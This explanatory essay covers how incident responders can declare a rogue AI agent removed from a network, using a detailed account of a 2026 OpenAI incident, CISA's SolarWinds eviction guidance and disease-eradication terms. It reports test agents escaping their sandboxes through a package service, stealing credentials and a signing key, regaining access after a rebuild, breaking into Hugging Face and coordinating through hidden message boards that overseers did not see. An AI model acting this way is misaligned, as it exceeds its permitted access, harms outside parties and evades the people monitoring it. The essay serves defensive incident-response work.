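# Declaring an AI agent removed from a network when it could find its way back in

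## What it means to say an agent is gone

Incident response means detecting an intrusion into a computer network, stopping it, removing the intruder and restoring the network to normal use. It ends when someone declares that the intruder is gone. For most of the field's history, the intruder was a person, or a program that a person had written and aimed at a target. In 2026, defenders also had to remove AI agents, some of which had got into systems nobody had aimed them at. That October, according to *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026), the standards institute NIST, the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Security Agency listed ten voluntary practices for handling such cases, from preparation through to reporting.

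An AI agent is harder to declare gone because a capable one may find a new way into the network even if it has kept none of its old ones. Defenders can remove the agent completely and still see it return the following week. Whether their declaration was false then depends on exactly what they declared.

### Agents and the access they come to hold

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools and left to act over many steps. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a cycle in which the system perceives its surroundings, reasons about what to do, acts and observes the result, repeating until it reaches its goal or runs out of budget. The tools make a text generator capable of doing damage. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agents already in use, one test of whether a system counted was, in practice, whether it had write access to a computer and could choose its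 own tools. An agent usually also has a memory and a set of permissions, both of which appear in the law firm Reed Smith's description of joint guidance from CISA, the NSA and their counterparts in four other countries.

Somebody has to grant an agent some access for it to work, but it can gain more in fairly ordinary ways. It may find a password that an employee left exposed, or exploit a flaw in a service it was meant to use for something else. An outside attacker may also direct an agent at a network it was never authorized to enter. An agent that loses its extra access may regain it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a case in which agents under test regained internet access within three days of the company opening a security incident.

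An agent can cause a security incident without malice. NIST's current guidance, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), takes its definition of an incident from a US statute, which covers anything that "actually or imminently jeopardizes, without lawful authority," the security of information. An agent pursuing a harmless task by forbidden means fits that wording, although every example the guidance then lists involves an attacker.

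A *foothold* is any working access that the intruder still has, such as an account it can log in to, a key that still opens something, or its own code still running. The term is standard. CISA's *Federal Government Cybersecurity Incident and Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2024), for instance, warns that intruders who have gained a foothold often switch to the system's built-in tools to avoid detection. A *leftover* is something the agent wrote or stored, inside or outside the network, that it or another agent could use again. For example, a stolen password that still works is a foothold, while a note explaining where the agent found the password is a leftover, which may stay useful long after someone has changed the password.

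The other two words apply when defenders see the agent again after they thought they had removed it. A *survivor* is a foothold they never removed. A *return* is access the agent regained after removal, either by a new route or with the help of a leftover. The two can look identical when discovered, but they call for different repairs. A survivor means the removal failed, while a return means the removal may have been complete and the barriers were too weak.

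### Containment, eradication and recovery

Incident responders divide the work after detection into stages, and the names of the stages are easy to mistake for claims about the intruder.

Containment means stopping the intruder from doing more, before anyone has fully removed its access. Nelson and colleagues describe it as preventing the expansion of an incident. Defenders might cut a machine off from the network or quarantine a piece of malicious software. This gives them time, though sometimes less than it seems to. NIST's *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide*, the 2012 predecessor of the current guidance, includes an example of a malicious program that reacts to disconnection by destroying the data on the machine it occupies. CISA uses the word more broadly. In its playbooks, containment aims to limit the damage "by removing the adversary's access", which is a large part of NIST's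 next stage. So two teams can both report that an intruder is contained when one has isolated it and the other has revoked its passwords. The narrower sense is safer to adopt because it doesn't allow a contained agent to be treated as a removed one.

In incident response, eradication means removing every foothold and closing the weaknesses that the intruder used. Nelson and colleagues give as examples deleting malicious software, disabling breached accounts, and finding and fixing all the vulnerabilities that the intruder exploited. Eradication in this sense doesn't include fixing flaws that the intruder never exploited, even those it might easily find next time.

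Recovery puts the systems back into service. Staff restore machines from clean backups or rebuild them, change passwords, and confirm that everything works. How far they go depends on how well they understand the intrusion. Nelson and colleagues write that if the intruder is highly sophisticated and its methods are not fully known, it may be necessary to replace the hardware of every compromised machine.

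### Three claims under one word

A manager who hears that the team has "eradicated" an agent could reasonably take this to mean any of the following:

- No foothold remains now.
- The known routes are closed.
- The agent could not get in again.

NIST's account of eradication covers the first two. It does not cover the last, which is probably the one the manager cares about most.

Suppose a burglar steals a house key. The owner finds out, searches every room, finds nobody and changes the lock. The stolen key now opens nothing, so the burglar has no foothold, and the route that the burglar used is closed. Could the burglar get in again? That depends on the windows, the back door and how good the burglar is at picking locks, and a new lock on the front door improves none of these. It is true that no foothold remains, and it may well be false that the burglar could not get in again. (The claims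 can also come apart in another way. If the burglar was hiding in the attic while the owner changed the lock, the known route is closed and a foothold remains.)

Householders and, for the most part, incident responders accept that an intruder who has been removed may return. According to NIST's 2012 guide, a resource that has been attacked successfully is often attacked again, or other resources in the same organisation are attacked "in a similar manner". If the next attack resembles the last, closing the known routes provides a good deal of protection. It provides less against an intruder that can find flaws for itself, because its next attempt need not resemble its last.

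The claims also need different evidence. Defenders can search the network for a remaining foothold, and they can test whether a known route is closed by trying it. Neither check can establish that the agent could not get in again, because that claim covers every route, including undiscovered ones, and depends on the skill of whoever is trying. It can become false even if the network does not change, since a more capable model might succeed next year where this one would fail today.

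### Elimination and eradication in disease control

Public health officials ran into the same ambiguity decades earlier and did more to sort it out. The standard treatment is Dowdle's 1998 paper, *The Principles of Disease Elimination and Eradication*, which reports the conclusions of a workshop held the year before. Dowdle noted that earlier writers had used "eradication" to mean several things. Some meant the extinction of the pathogen, and others meant an end to transmission within a specified area, which is a far smaller achievement.

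The workshop replaced the single word with a series of increasingly strong terms. *Control* reduces a disease to a locally acceptable level. *Elimination* reduces it to zero in a defined geographical area, but requires continued measures to keep it there. The workshop distinguished eliminating a disease from eliminating the infection that causes it, and gave measles and polio as examples of the latter. *Eradication* permanently reduces an infection to zero worldwide, as happened with smallpox, so the measures are no longer needed. *Extinction* means the pathogen no longer exists in nature or in any laboratory. Dowdle had no example of extinction. Smallpox does not qualify because two laboratories still hold the virus, according to the CDC, the US public health agency.

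Saying that an agent has no foothold in a network now is like saying that a disease has been eliminated from a country. Both claims mean that none is left in a stated territory, and both can stop being true. Saying that the agent could not get in again is like saying that a disease has been eradicated, because only a claim that strong would justify the defenders in standing down. Closing the known routes is more like a vaccination programme, one of the measures that keep a country free of a disease, than like elimination or eradication.

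So the two professions mean very different things by "eradication". Incident responders use the word for what Dowdle would call elimination at best, a local result that depends on continued effort. Someone who knows the word from smallpox will think the responder is promising much more than they meant to.

Dowdle's conditions for eradication also suggest why that larger promise usually can't be kept. One condition is that the pathogen has no other reservoir, meaning a host or habitat where it can persist and from which it can return. An AI model generally has one, because its developer keeps checkpoints. These are saved versions of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and the developer can use them to run the model again. If the weights are public, anyone can. The owner of a network can clear an agent out of that network but has no power over these other copies.

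The comparison with disease is limited. Measles enters a country in much the same way each time, and health officials know what to guard against, but an agent can look for new routes. The "continued measures" in Dowdle's definitions would therefore have to do more against an agent than against a virus. The definitions also did not settle the debate within public health. A report of the 1998 Atlanta conference on eradication, which the CDC published, proposed simplified versions and predicted that the debate would go on.

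### Two ways to be wrong

Once the agent stops appearing, the defenders have to decide when to declare it gone, and they can make two mistakes. A *false all-clear* is declaring the agent gone while it is still present. Staff reconnect the machines, relax the extra monitoring and return to their other work, and the agent continues with fewer people watching. The opposite mistake is to keep searching after the agent has gone, which keeps systems offline and specialists occupied for no gain.

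A team can declare an agent gone too early or search for it too long, and avoiding one error makes the other more likely. The pressure is mostly to stop searching, because work is lost every day the search continues, while the harm from a false all-clear stays hidden until somebody finds the agent. Businesses want the all-clear immediately, but Nelson and colleagues note that recovery from an incident, which once took a day or two, now often takes weeks or months.

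A search that finds nothing is not enough to establish that an agent is gone, because the search may have missed it. Nelson and colleagues warn that if responders skip the hunt for signs of persistence (the means by which an intruder keeps its access), or do it superficially, the incident may continue indefinitely on other machines without anyone's knowledge. An absence of alerts from monitoring deserves the same suspicion. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not learn for about a week that its agents had broken into another company.

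Interpreting a search that found nothing requires two more pieces of information. One is the *surveillance sensitivity*, the probability that the search would find the intruder if it were still present. If ten networks each still contained an intruder, a search with 90 percent sensitivity would find about nine of them. At 10 percent sensitivity it would find about one, and the other nine search teams would truthfully report that they had found nothing.

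The other is the *prior*, the probability that the removal succeeded, judged before the follow-up search begins. Suppose two companies run the same search and find nothing. One had rebuilt every affected machine from clean copies and replaced every password, while the other had deleted only the three accounts it knew about. The first company has much better reason to think that the agent is gone. A company that can estimate neither the prior nor the sensitivity cannot judge how much confidence a clean search justifies. A later section gives the formulas for combining the two.

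An excellent search supports the claim that the agent has no foothold in the network now, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the agent could get back in.

### What a declaration has to specify

Nelson and colleagues recommend that organisations declare the end of recovery "based on criteria", but they leave the criteria to the organisation. The one recommendation attached to that item concerns the after-action report. Anyone declaring an agent gone has to specify which of the three claims they are making and give four particulars, so that others can use or check the declaration.

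A claim that an agent is gone must specify what it counts as the agent. This might be one running copy, every copy started from the same model, or any agent that could pick up what the first one left behind. Shutting down one copy does not show that the rest are gone.

A declaration that an agent is gone must name the systems it covers, which correspond to Dowdle's defined geographical area. An all-clear for the office network does not cover a supplier's servers or a cloud account that nobody searched. If the boundary is not explicit, readers will tend to assume that the declaration covers everything they are worried about.

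A declaration that an agent is gone must state the period it covers. The claim that no foothold remains applies to a particular date, and it becomes less reliable as time passes after the search. A claim about whether the agent will return needs a length of time, because an agent is more likely to get back in within a year than within a week.

A declaration that an agent is gone must also state how confident it is possible to be, and the search and prior judgement behind that confidence. Certainty is impossible because no practical search is sure to find every copy. "We are 95 percent confident that on 1 March no copy of this model held working access to our payroll and email systems" is a narrow statement, but it can be checked, and it would remain true if the agent found a new way in on 2 March.

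## How agents regained access at OpenAI in July 2026

On 5 July 2026 OpenAI removed a group of its own AI agents from an internal service they had taken over, and early the next morning it put a clean replacement online. About 47 hours later, agents were using the replacement to reach the public internet, which OpenAI had meant to prevent. Then on 19 July, agents running on a different model took administrator control of the same service, using key material that earlier agents had left there. This is the best-documented public case of agents regaining access after defenders thought they had dealt with the problem. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), Anthropic and Meta both said in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during testing.

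Most of the documentation comes from OpenAI, which published a technical report on 26 August with a table of events timed to the minute in coordinated universal time (UTC). Forlini noted that the report contained no code excerpts, whereas Hugging Face, a company the agents went on to attack, had published specific code and evidence from its own systems. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published an independent account of six days they spent at OpenAI's offices, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

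Almost everything they examined dates from 7 to 13 July, so OpenAI's own account is the only source for the removals before and after that period and for the events of 19 July. OpenAI's word has since been disputed in at least one respect. In October, Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that three former employees had published a letter answering allegations about their dismissal, and that OpenAI had replied with a memo and a public statement.

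### How the agents took over the package service

OpenAI was training and testing the agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. The agents needed to install software, so OpenAI let them fetch packages from its own copy of Artifactory, a commercial package server made by JFrog. This server was one of the few things outside the sandbox that an agent could access, and it was connected to the internet so that it could download packages.

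The trouble began with tasks that the agents had no legitimate way to complete. On 8 May OpenAI gave an agent without internet access a spreadsheet exercise that depended on online files. The agent tried and failed to reach the internet through the package service, but wrote a file there in the process. Four days later another agent, also missing a file it needed, left a note in the service asking whether any other agent had it. More agents found the notes and added their own, turning the service into a message board. On 26 May agents got the service to fetch outside pages for them, relying partly on what they had read on the board.

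In June, OpenAI began training an experimental model that it described as highly persistent. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates the start to 11 June, based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. Agents running on this model did most of the damage in July. On 26 June, agents taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can exploit security flaws, used a previously unknown flaw in the package service to get administrator credentials. They had the credentials at 20:15 UTC and had created two administrator accounts by 20:37. Three days later they were running their own code on the service.

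### The removal on 5 and 6 July

Agents used OpenAI's package service so heavily that it went down late on 4 July. Staff restoring it noticed odd activity and opened a security incident at 19:50 on 5 July. They found an unauthorized user account, unapproved repositories and add-on scripts, and altered settings, which together meant that an intruder had administrator control.

The responders' next steps were pretty good by the ordinary standards of incident response. They took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. They then built a new copy of the service instead of cleaning the old one, and had it online by 01:16 on 6 July, less than five and a half hours after opening the incident. They stopped giving new workloads the shared credential that the agents had started from, blocked the path that had led to administrator control, and restricted the kinds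 of request agents could make. They reported the flaw to JFrog the same day.

Unlike deletion, a rebuild also removes things nobody has listed. OpenAI describes its responders finding one unauthorized account on 5 July, but its table of events shows that agents created two. A fresh copy of the service would have contained neither.

The rebuild also erased the message board. Willison lists deleting the messages among the steps OpenAI took, but OpenAI, writing three weeks later, called the deletion a side effect. OpenAI's account fits better with its statement that the leaders of the response didn't know about the board or what the agents' communication meant. If they didn't know that agents had been teaching one another how to get out, they had little reason to ask what else the agents might have learned.

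At 12:56 on 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed. OpenAI does not say who or what made these attempts, but they are the closest thing to a test of the repair that its account describes. On 7 July OpenAI approved a restart, and the cyber evaluations resumed.

### The return on 8 July

At 00:06 on 8 July, an agent working on a cyber task opened the public bug tracker of an open-source project. It had again reached the internet through the package service. OpenAI attributes this to a separate, previously unknown weakness.

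Agents took longer to regain administrator control. They obtained new access tokens on 9 July, but their attempts to become administrators failed. They succeeded at 08:46 on 13 July through another unknown flaw, which let them run code on the service and steal the key it used to sign administrator credentials. How long the agents took to return therefore depends on which access one counts and when one starts measuring.

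| From (UTC) | To (UTC) | Elapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt service online, 6 July 01:16 | Internet access, 8 July 00:06 | 46 hours 50 minutes |
| Three failed attempts, 6 July 12:56 | Internet access, 8 July 00:06 | 35 hours 10 minutes |
| Earliest test runs in the data of Wijk and colleagues, 7 July, about 21:00 | Internet access, 8 July 00:06 | About 3 hours |
| Rebuilt service online, 6 July 01:16 | Administrator access, 13 July 08:46 | 7 days 7 hours 30 minutes |

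(In a timeline graphic in its blog post, OpenAI lists the rebuild under 8 July, the same day as the return. The technical report is more precise, and Wijk and colleagues also date the switch to the new service to 6 July.)

The 47-hour figure is accurate, but it makes the repair look more effective than it was. The agents that got out were doing cyber evaluations, which did not resume until 7 July, so the agents most likely to find a way out were not running for much of that time. The barrier held against them for about 24 hours at most, and possibly closer to three. The three-hour estimate is uncertain because the transcripts came mostly from agents that used the later message board, and the agent that got out at 00:06 may have started earlier.

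The agents got out so quickly partly because the restart gave them the same tasks and the same package service as before. OpenAI found that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. An agent stuck on one of them had a reason to look for help outside its sandbox, and revoking old credentials didn't change that. The number of agents also made escape more likely. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents, many of which ran for days. If one agent in ten thousand would stumble on a given flaw, some agent in a run of that size will probably find it.

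It is harder to say whether the agents remembered anything from before the rebuild. By the end of 8 July they were exchanging messages again, this time by writing them into folder names. Wijk and colleagues traced the main new board to one agent. Its recorded reasoning shows that it discovered it could create folders, experimented with them, and only about seven hours later thought of using them to ask for help. It did not know about another board that agents had started earlier that day. This looks like rediscovery, but OpenAI points out that the model behind these agents was partly trained while the old board and the old internet access existed, and that training had reinforced the habit of improvising such channels. An agent trained this way could set up a new channel without notes from earlier agents.

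Either way, a search of the rebuilt service on 7 July for strange accounts, scripts or messages would probably have found none, and that result would have been correct, because the weakness was in the service itself.

Some of OpenAI's other barriers worked. On 9 July the company's outbound network controls blocked an agent that had broken out of its sandbox from reaching the internet directly, but the agent then went out through the package service. Over the next four days agents found login credentials that users of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, had exposed online. The agents used these credentials to break into Hugging Face and eventually ran code on 41 of its servers. Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July.

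### The return on 19 July

Agents regained administrator control on 13 July, but OpenAI did not notice. At 12:03 on 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity by identities connected with the package service.

That day, agents attacked OpenAI's systems in two separate ways. In one test run, they used a recently published operating-system flaw to take over a machine the package service ran on, and spread from there. In another run, agents from a different internal model came across the signing key that earlier agents had stolen, along with the means of using it, in a part of the service's storage that anyone could read without logging in. They used the key to make a new administrator credential, which the service accepted.

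OpenAI observes that agents able to make new credentials did not need to keep a hidden program on the service. This makes detection harder for responders, who tend to look for unfamiliar accounts and running code. The key material was just stored data, and a single section of the storage held about 20 million files and directories, according to Wijk and colleagues.

The event of 19 July was partly a survival of earlier access and partly a return. Responders had removed nothing since 6 July, and the stolen key had worked since 13 July. Nobody had revoked it because nobody knew about it. But the agents that used the key on 19 July had not stolen it. They ran on a different model, in a different test, and had no administrator access until they found what the other agents had left.

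OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert. Before then, at 14:43, agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and at 16:48 an agent had created another administrator account, which responders deleted about eight hours later.

### The removals of 20 July

In the first hours of 20 July, responders shut down six workloads the agents had created, disabled 311 repositories agents had used for messages, and deleted 22 administrator accounts. They blocked the route agents had used to run code on the package service, and another that had given agents control of a whole cluster of machines. They wiped and reinstalled the machines they knew were compromised, removed the known footholds, and began a full rebuild of the cluster, its database and its storage.

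As on 6 July, the rebuild matters more than the counts, provided that nothing harmful comes back with the restored data.

OpenAI also went further than it had two weeks earlier. On 6 July it had repaired the package service and given it back to the agents. On 20 July it blocked the research sandboxes from using the service, and it later removed the service from that environment altogether. It stopped ExploitGym from running at all and, at first, denied the sandboxes any outbound network access. (By 29 July it had shut down the models concerned as well.)

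OpenAI did not discover the extent of the agents' activity until 20 July. Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an outside account, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of the credentials while dealing with its own intrusion. Three days earlier, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

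### Warnings before the removals

OpenAI could have acted sooner. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, the day after agents became administrators of the package service, a monitoring tool reported them scanning the research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and worked out that the agents were using the package service as a message board and to reach other machines. On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. The agents kept their administrator access for eight more days, until they overloaded the service.

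Two groups inside OpenAI had seen the message board before 5 July, but the leaders of the response that day did not know about it. The evidence they had pointed to a compromised server, and rebuilding is a sensible answer to that. If they had seen the board, they would have known that a large number of agents were pooling what they learned about the server, which a rebuild does not address.

OpenAI may have received earlier warnings about its monitoring in general. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening of a *New York Times* report that two employees had told executives they were worried about inadequate monitoring of new models during testing. According to the *Times*, executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible, and the employees said no new security measures followed. OpenAI conceded in its technical report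 that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and changed "could" to "should" in the blog post it published the same day.

OpenAI uses automated monitors to check its models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write out as text, for signs of trouble. In July, it used such monitors elsewhere but not on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have caught the agents' initial activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

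This is OpenAI's own estimate, which Wijk and colleagues did not test because the effectiveness of safeguards was outside the scope of their investigation. OpenAI had also used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at catching such behaviour, so a good score on the same incident is not very surprising. "More than a day" is also imprecise. Agents first extracted data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 on 11 July, so a warning just over a day earlier could have come early on 10 July, two days after the agents had regained internet access. The estimate could be correct even if the monitors would have missed the agents' return when it happened.

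### Resuming work as an all-clear

There is no record of anyone at OpenAI formally declaring the agents gone on 7 July. The company approved a restart and launched the evaluations. In practice this served as an all-clear, because it again exposed the service that agents had just taken over to a very large number of agents, without the monitors that might have caught them. Since nobody had to make an explicit declaration, the company could restart without saying which claim it was relying on.

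OpenAI had decent evidence that the known route to administrator control was closed, and nothing published since suggests otherwise. But the restart depended on the broader claim that agents could not get out or take over again. That claim proved false on 8 July, when agents regained access after at most about a day of renewed testing.

The events of 19 July undermine a different assurance, that nothing of the agent is running. OpenAI had not claimed this, and could not have, because it did not yet know about the takeover on 13 July. If it had known, it could have stopped every agent involved, deleted every account they had made, and truthfully said that nothing of those agents was running. But unless it had also replaced the signing key, an agent from another model could still have read the stored material and made itself an administrator.

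## Removing an intruder and checking that the removal worked

In July 2026 OpenAI took less than six hours to revoke its agents' credentials and replace the service they had taken over. Getting a skilled human intruder out of a large organisation usually takes much longer. CISA's *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* (2021), one of the most detailed public procedures, told US government agencies to expect three to five days without an internet connection.

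CISA wrote the guidance for agencies affected by the SolarWinds compromise, which came to light in December 2020. The intruders, whom the US government later identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service, had added malicious code to Orion, SolarWinds' network-monitoring product. They got past multi-factor authentication and moved into Microsoft cloud accounts by compromising the systems that verify users' identities. *Remediating Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* (2021), CISA's short briefing for senior leaders, warned that the intruders had also "created backdoors to enable their return".

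### Finding the whole intrusion first

Agencies had to work out how far the intrusion extended before they removed anything. CISA's definition of the network to be cleared included every machine that trusted a system running the affected Orion software or shared any login details with one. It covered a server in another city that accepted the same administrator password, but could leave out a nearby machine that shared nothing with Orion.

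Responders then had to list every credential stored or used on the SolarWinds server and trace which systems each one had been used to access. If an agency couldn't confirm that all of this activity was harmless, it had to assume that the intruders held the most powerful credentials on the server. The rule was strict because the intruders might have had access for months, and a login with a stolen password looks much like any other login.

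CISA's general playbooks for federal agencies explain that responders should hold back until this work is done because intruders often have several backdoors and can "hop back into 'clean' areas" if the removal is badly coordinated. If responders delete only one of an intruder's three backdoors, the intruder learns that somebody is looking and can use the other two to install more. CISA also told the SolarWinds victims not to discuss their plans on any compromised system, since the intruders might be reading the messages.

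The intruder carries on while defenders wait, so the harm from waiting depends on how fast the intruder works. A spy who has been reading email since the spring will probably do little extra harm in another week, but OpenAI's agents were reading stored secrets within three hours of the alert on 19 July. Defenders facing agents may have to act on a much less complete picture of the intrusion and accept a greater risk of missing part of it.

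To prepare, agencies also cut back their firewall rules, restricted connections between workstations, and kept every machine switched on so that it would receive the coming changes. A laptop that was at home and missed the eviction could reintroduce the compromise, so CISA suggested confining such machines to a small isolated network until staff had verified them.

### The eviction in order

CISA told agencies to complete the following steps fully and in this order:

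1. Disconnect the network from the internet.
2. Reset, twice, the master key behind the network's login tickets.
3. Remove the malicious software that the preparation turned up.
4. Check the software on network equipment against the manufacturer's known good version, reload it if possible, and restart.
5. Cancel any multi-factor login tokens that look suspicious or that nobody can account for.
6. Rebuild compromised machines.
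7. Regain control of the administrator accounts, and give each one only the privileges its job requires.
8. Replace passwords, keys and other secrets throughout the network.
9. Cut the link between the office network and the cloud, and repair the cloud accounts.
10. Clear the stored records of internet addresses and restart every server and workstation.
11. Verify that all of this is complete.

CISA rarely explains the order of its steps, but most of the reasons are easy to work out. Disconnecting the network comes first because it stops the intruders from sending commands or reacting to the later steps. If responders deleted backdoors while the network was still online, the intruders could install new ones on machines nobody had reached yet.

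CISA allowed a narrower disconnection if an agency could identify every compromised machine and account and take them all offline. It warned that intruders with widespread stolen credentials will often look like ordinary users. An agency choosing this option would therefore need to be very sure that it had found every compromised machine and account.

Windows networks use tickets to prove who a user is, and anyone with the master key can forge a ticket for any user. Changing everyone's password achieves little while an intruder has the key. Agencies had to reset the key twice because Windows still accepts the previous key after one reset, and they had to let the first reset finish before starting the second. The signing key that OpenAI's agents stole in July was broadly similar.

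The agency rebuilds machines before replacing passwords. If an employee types a new password into a machine that still runs the intruder's code, the intruder may capture it, and all the disruption of the password reset will have achieved nothing. Until the passwords are replaced, however, anyone who stole the old ones could use them to get into the rebuilt machines. Keeping the network offline protects the agency during that period, which helps explain why CISA wanted it offline for days.

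The same reasoning applies in the cloud. CISA had agencies repair the cloud administrator accounts before cancelling everyone's login sessions, because an intruder who still controlled an administrator account could have opened new sessions.

### Cleaning or rebuilding

Responders can clean a compromised machine by finding and undoing whatever the intruder changed, or rebuild it by erasing it and reinstalling its software from a copy they trust.

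Cleaning is less disruptive, but it removes only the changes that responders have found, and they are more likely to miss one as the number of machines grows. If each of the 41 Hugging Face servers on which OpenAI's agents ran code had held one hidden change, and inspectors had an independent 95 percent chance of finding each, their chance of finding all 41 would have been about 12 percent.

CISA advised the SolarWinds victims to decide machine by machine whether to rebuild. They should rebuild any machine the intruders had altered, but might not need to rebuild one if the intruders had only read data on it and it showed no sign of alteration. This rule saves a lot of work, but a cursory inspection can miss alterations.

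CISA dropped the machine-by-machine approach when intruders had obtained administrator credentials or abused the identity system, because fixing individual machines and accounts would probably not remove them. An agency in that position had to treat everything that relied on the identity system as compromised and rebuild that system. Because these intruders were so capable, CISA thought the safest course in many cases was to rebuild the entire environment.

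Hugging Face faced this choice under pressure in July 2026. The agents had scattered code from their hacking test across the company's systems. According to Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*, staff struggled to tell this leftover code from real rootkits, which are programs that hide an intruder deep inside a machine. They rebuilt any system they had doubts about.

That account draws on the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), a report by an industry body. One of its co-authors, writing for the training organisation SANS, argued that rebuilding from known good copies "beats reconstructing a possibly hallucinated attack path". The path may be "hallucinated" because an AI agent can leave false entries in the logs, which the Alliance lists among the signs of an AI attacker. Investigators who trust such entries may spend days cleaning up after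 events that never happened and overlook real ones.

This is a good argument for rebuilding, but responders still have to find out how the intruder got in, because a rebuild brings back the original weaknesses along with everything else. OpenAI found this on 8 July, when agents got out through a flaw in its freshly rebuilt service. Recent backups may also contain the intruder's code if the intruder has been inside for months. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (Nelson et al., 2025) advises organisations to check backups for signs of compromise before restoring anything from them.

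Rebuilding a machine also does not always remove the intruder. The intruder may have been using a stolen password or a cloud account, and either will still work on the new machine.

### What counts as proof of removal

In the last step of the 2021 eviction, CISA had agencies check whether they had completed every task on every applicable system and account, cut off the machines they hadn't finished, applied the important patches, and added monitoring to the cloud.

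All of these questions are about the defenders' work and don't involve a search for the intruder, so a team could truthfully answer yes to each of them while an undiscovered backdoor kept running. The checklist is still useful, because a team that has finished every task is more likely to have removed the intruder than one that skipped half of them.

After verification, the agency's leaders received an assessment of the remaining risk and decided whether to reconnect. CISA wrote that this decision "depends on senior leadership's confidence in the actions taken" and set no threshold for it.

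CISA told agencies to stay vigilant in the "hours, days, and weeks" after they reconnected their networks, and expected their monitoring to help verify that all the intruders' activity had stopped. This timing makes some sense, because a hidden program that waits for outside instructions may do nothing while the network is offline. A few quiet days offline are therefore weak evidence that it isn't there. But the agency has to reconnect before it can get its best evidence.

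CISA gave the watch no fixed length. The guidance does contain a period of 60 days, which is easy to mistake for one, but agencies were to spend those 60 days tightening control of their administrator accounts, for example by giving administrators dedicated workstations and making their privileges expire. The watch was supposed to be long because these intruders had shown "extreme patience". An intruder prepared to wait three months would outlast a 60-day watch anyway. (A later section covers how to choose the length.)

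In *CISA Releases Eviction Guidance to Help Organizations Remove Russian State-Sponsored Threats*, Goldstein, then a senior CISA official, described the aim as helping organisations "reduce the likelihood that a threat actor retains a foothold". This is a much weaker claim than saying that an agency that followed the steps had evicted the intruder.

The general playbooks come closer to defining when a removal has succeeded. After carrying out the removal, an agency keeps monitoring. If it detects the intruder again, it contains the activity and goes back to analysis. If it detects nothing new, it moves on to recovery. CISA also tells agencies to allow "adequate time", without saying how much. An agency with almost no monitoring could meet this standard, and would probably meet it sooner than an agency with excellent monitoring.

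CISA recommends an independent test or review and, for advanced security teams only, imitating the intruder's methods to see whether the new defences detect them. Both would help to tell those agencies apart. The imitation test is the closest thing in the playbooks to measuring how good a search is, but CISA makes it optional and puts it after recovery.

A federal agency also can't close its own case. It has to send CISA its completed checklists and a final report, and CISA may ask for logs or further work before agreeing that the incident is over. This is a safeguard because CISA doesn't lose a day's work each time it decides the incident isn't over. But it is weaker than an independent search, because CISA mostly reviews what the agency has told it.

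NIST focuses on the moment before a restored system goes back into use, when staff should check it for indicators of compromise, fix the root causes of the incident, and verify that the restoration was correct and sufficient. An indicator of compromise is a technical trace that suggests an intrusion, such as a file or network address that investigators have linked to one. Checking for known traces is quick and catches an intruder who reuses old tools. CISA warns in its playbooks that intruders can defeat this kind of check by bringing in new tools or modifying their existing ones. An agent that writes its own code can do this easily.

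In July 2025 CISA announced a free planning tool in *Eviction Strategies Tool Released* (2025). Responders describe what the intruder did, and the tool matches the description to a database of more than 100 countermeasures and produces a removal plan. Jermaine Roebuck, CISA's associate director for threat hunting, said in the press release that organisations had struggled for years to find the right steps and put them in the right order. CISA's announcement doesn't describe a test of whether the plan worked. The plan also depends on what responders enter, which can include behaviour they have seen or know about from intelligence reports, but not behaviour that nobody suspects.

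### The Salt Typhoon intrusions

The attacks on US telephone companies by Salt Typhoon, a hacking group thought to work for the Chinese government, show how hard it is to conclude from one successful removal that intruders are gone from every network. Gallagher (2026) reports in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* that the group breached at least nine US telecommunications and broadband providers, including Verizon, AT&T and Lumen. The hackers' targets included the phone of Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate.

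T-Mobile did better than most. Its staff spent months in 2024 looking for suspicious activity and caught the intrusion early. According to SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026), the company's security chief and three colleagues then went to a data centre in Bellevue, Washington, and cut the cable of a compromised system.

Cutting a cable is about the most reliable form of containment. It works immediately, whatever software the intruder has installed, but it only isolates the system at the end of the cable. T-Mobile's evidence that the hackers had no other system has to come from the months of searching, and the strength of that evidence depends on how sensitive the search was. Verizon and AT&T need evidence of their own. Gallagher's count, from November 2026, is of companies that the hackers got into, so it would stay the same even if every one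 of them had since got the hackers out.

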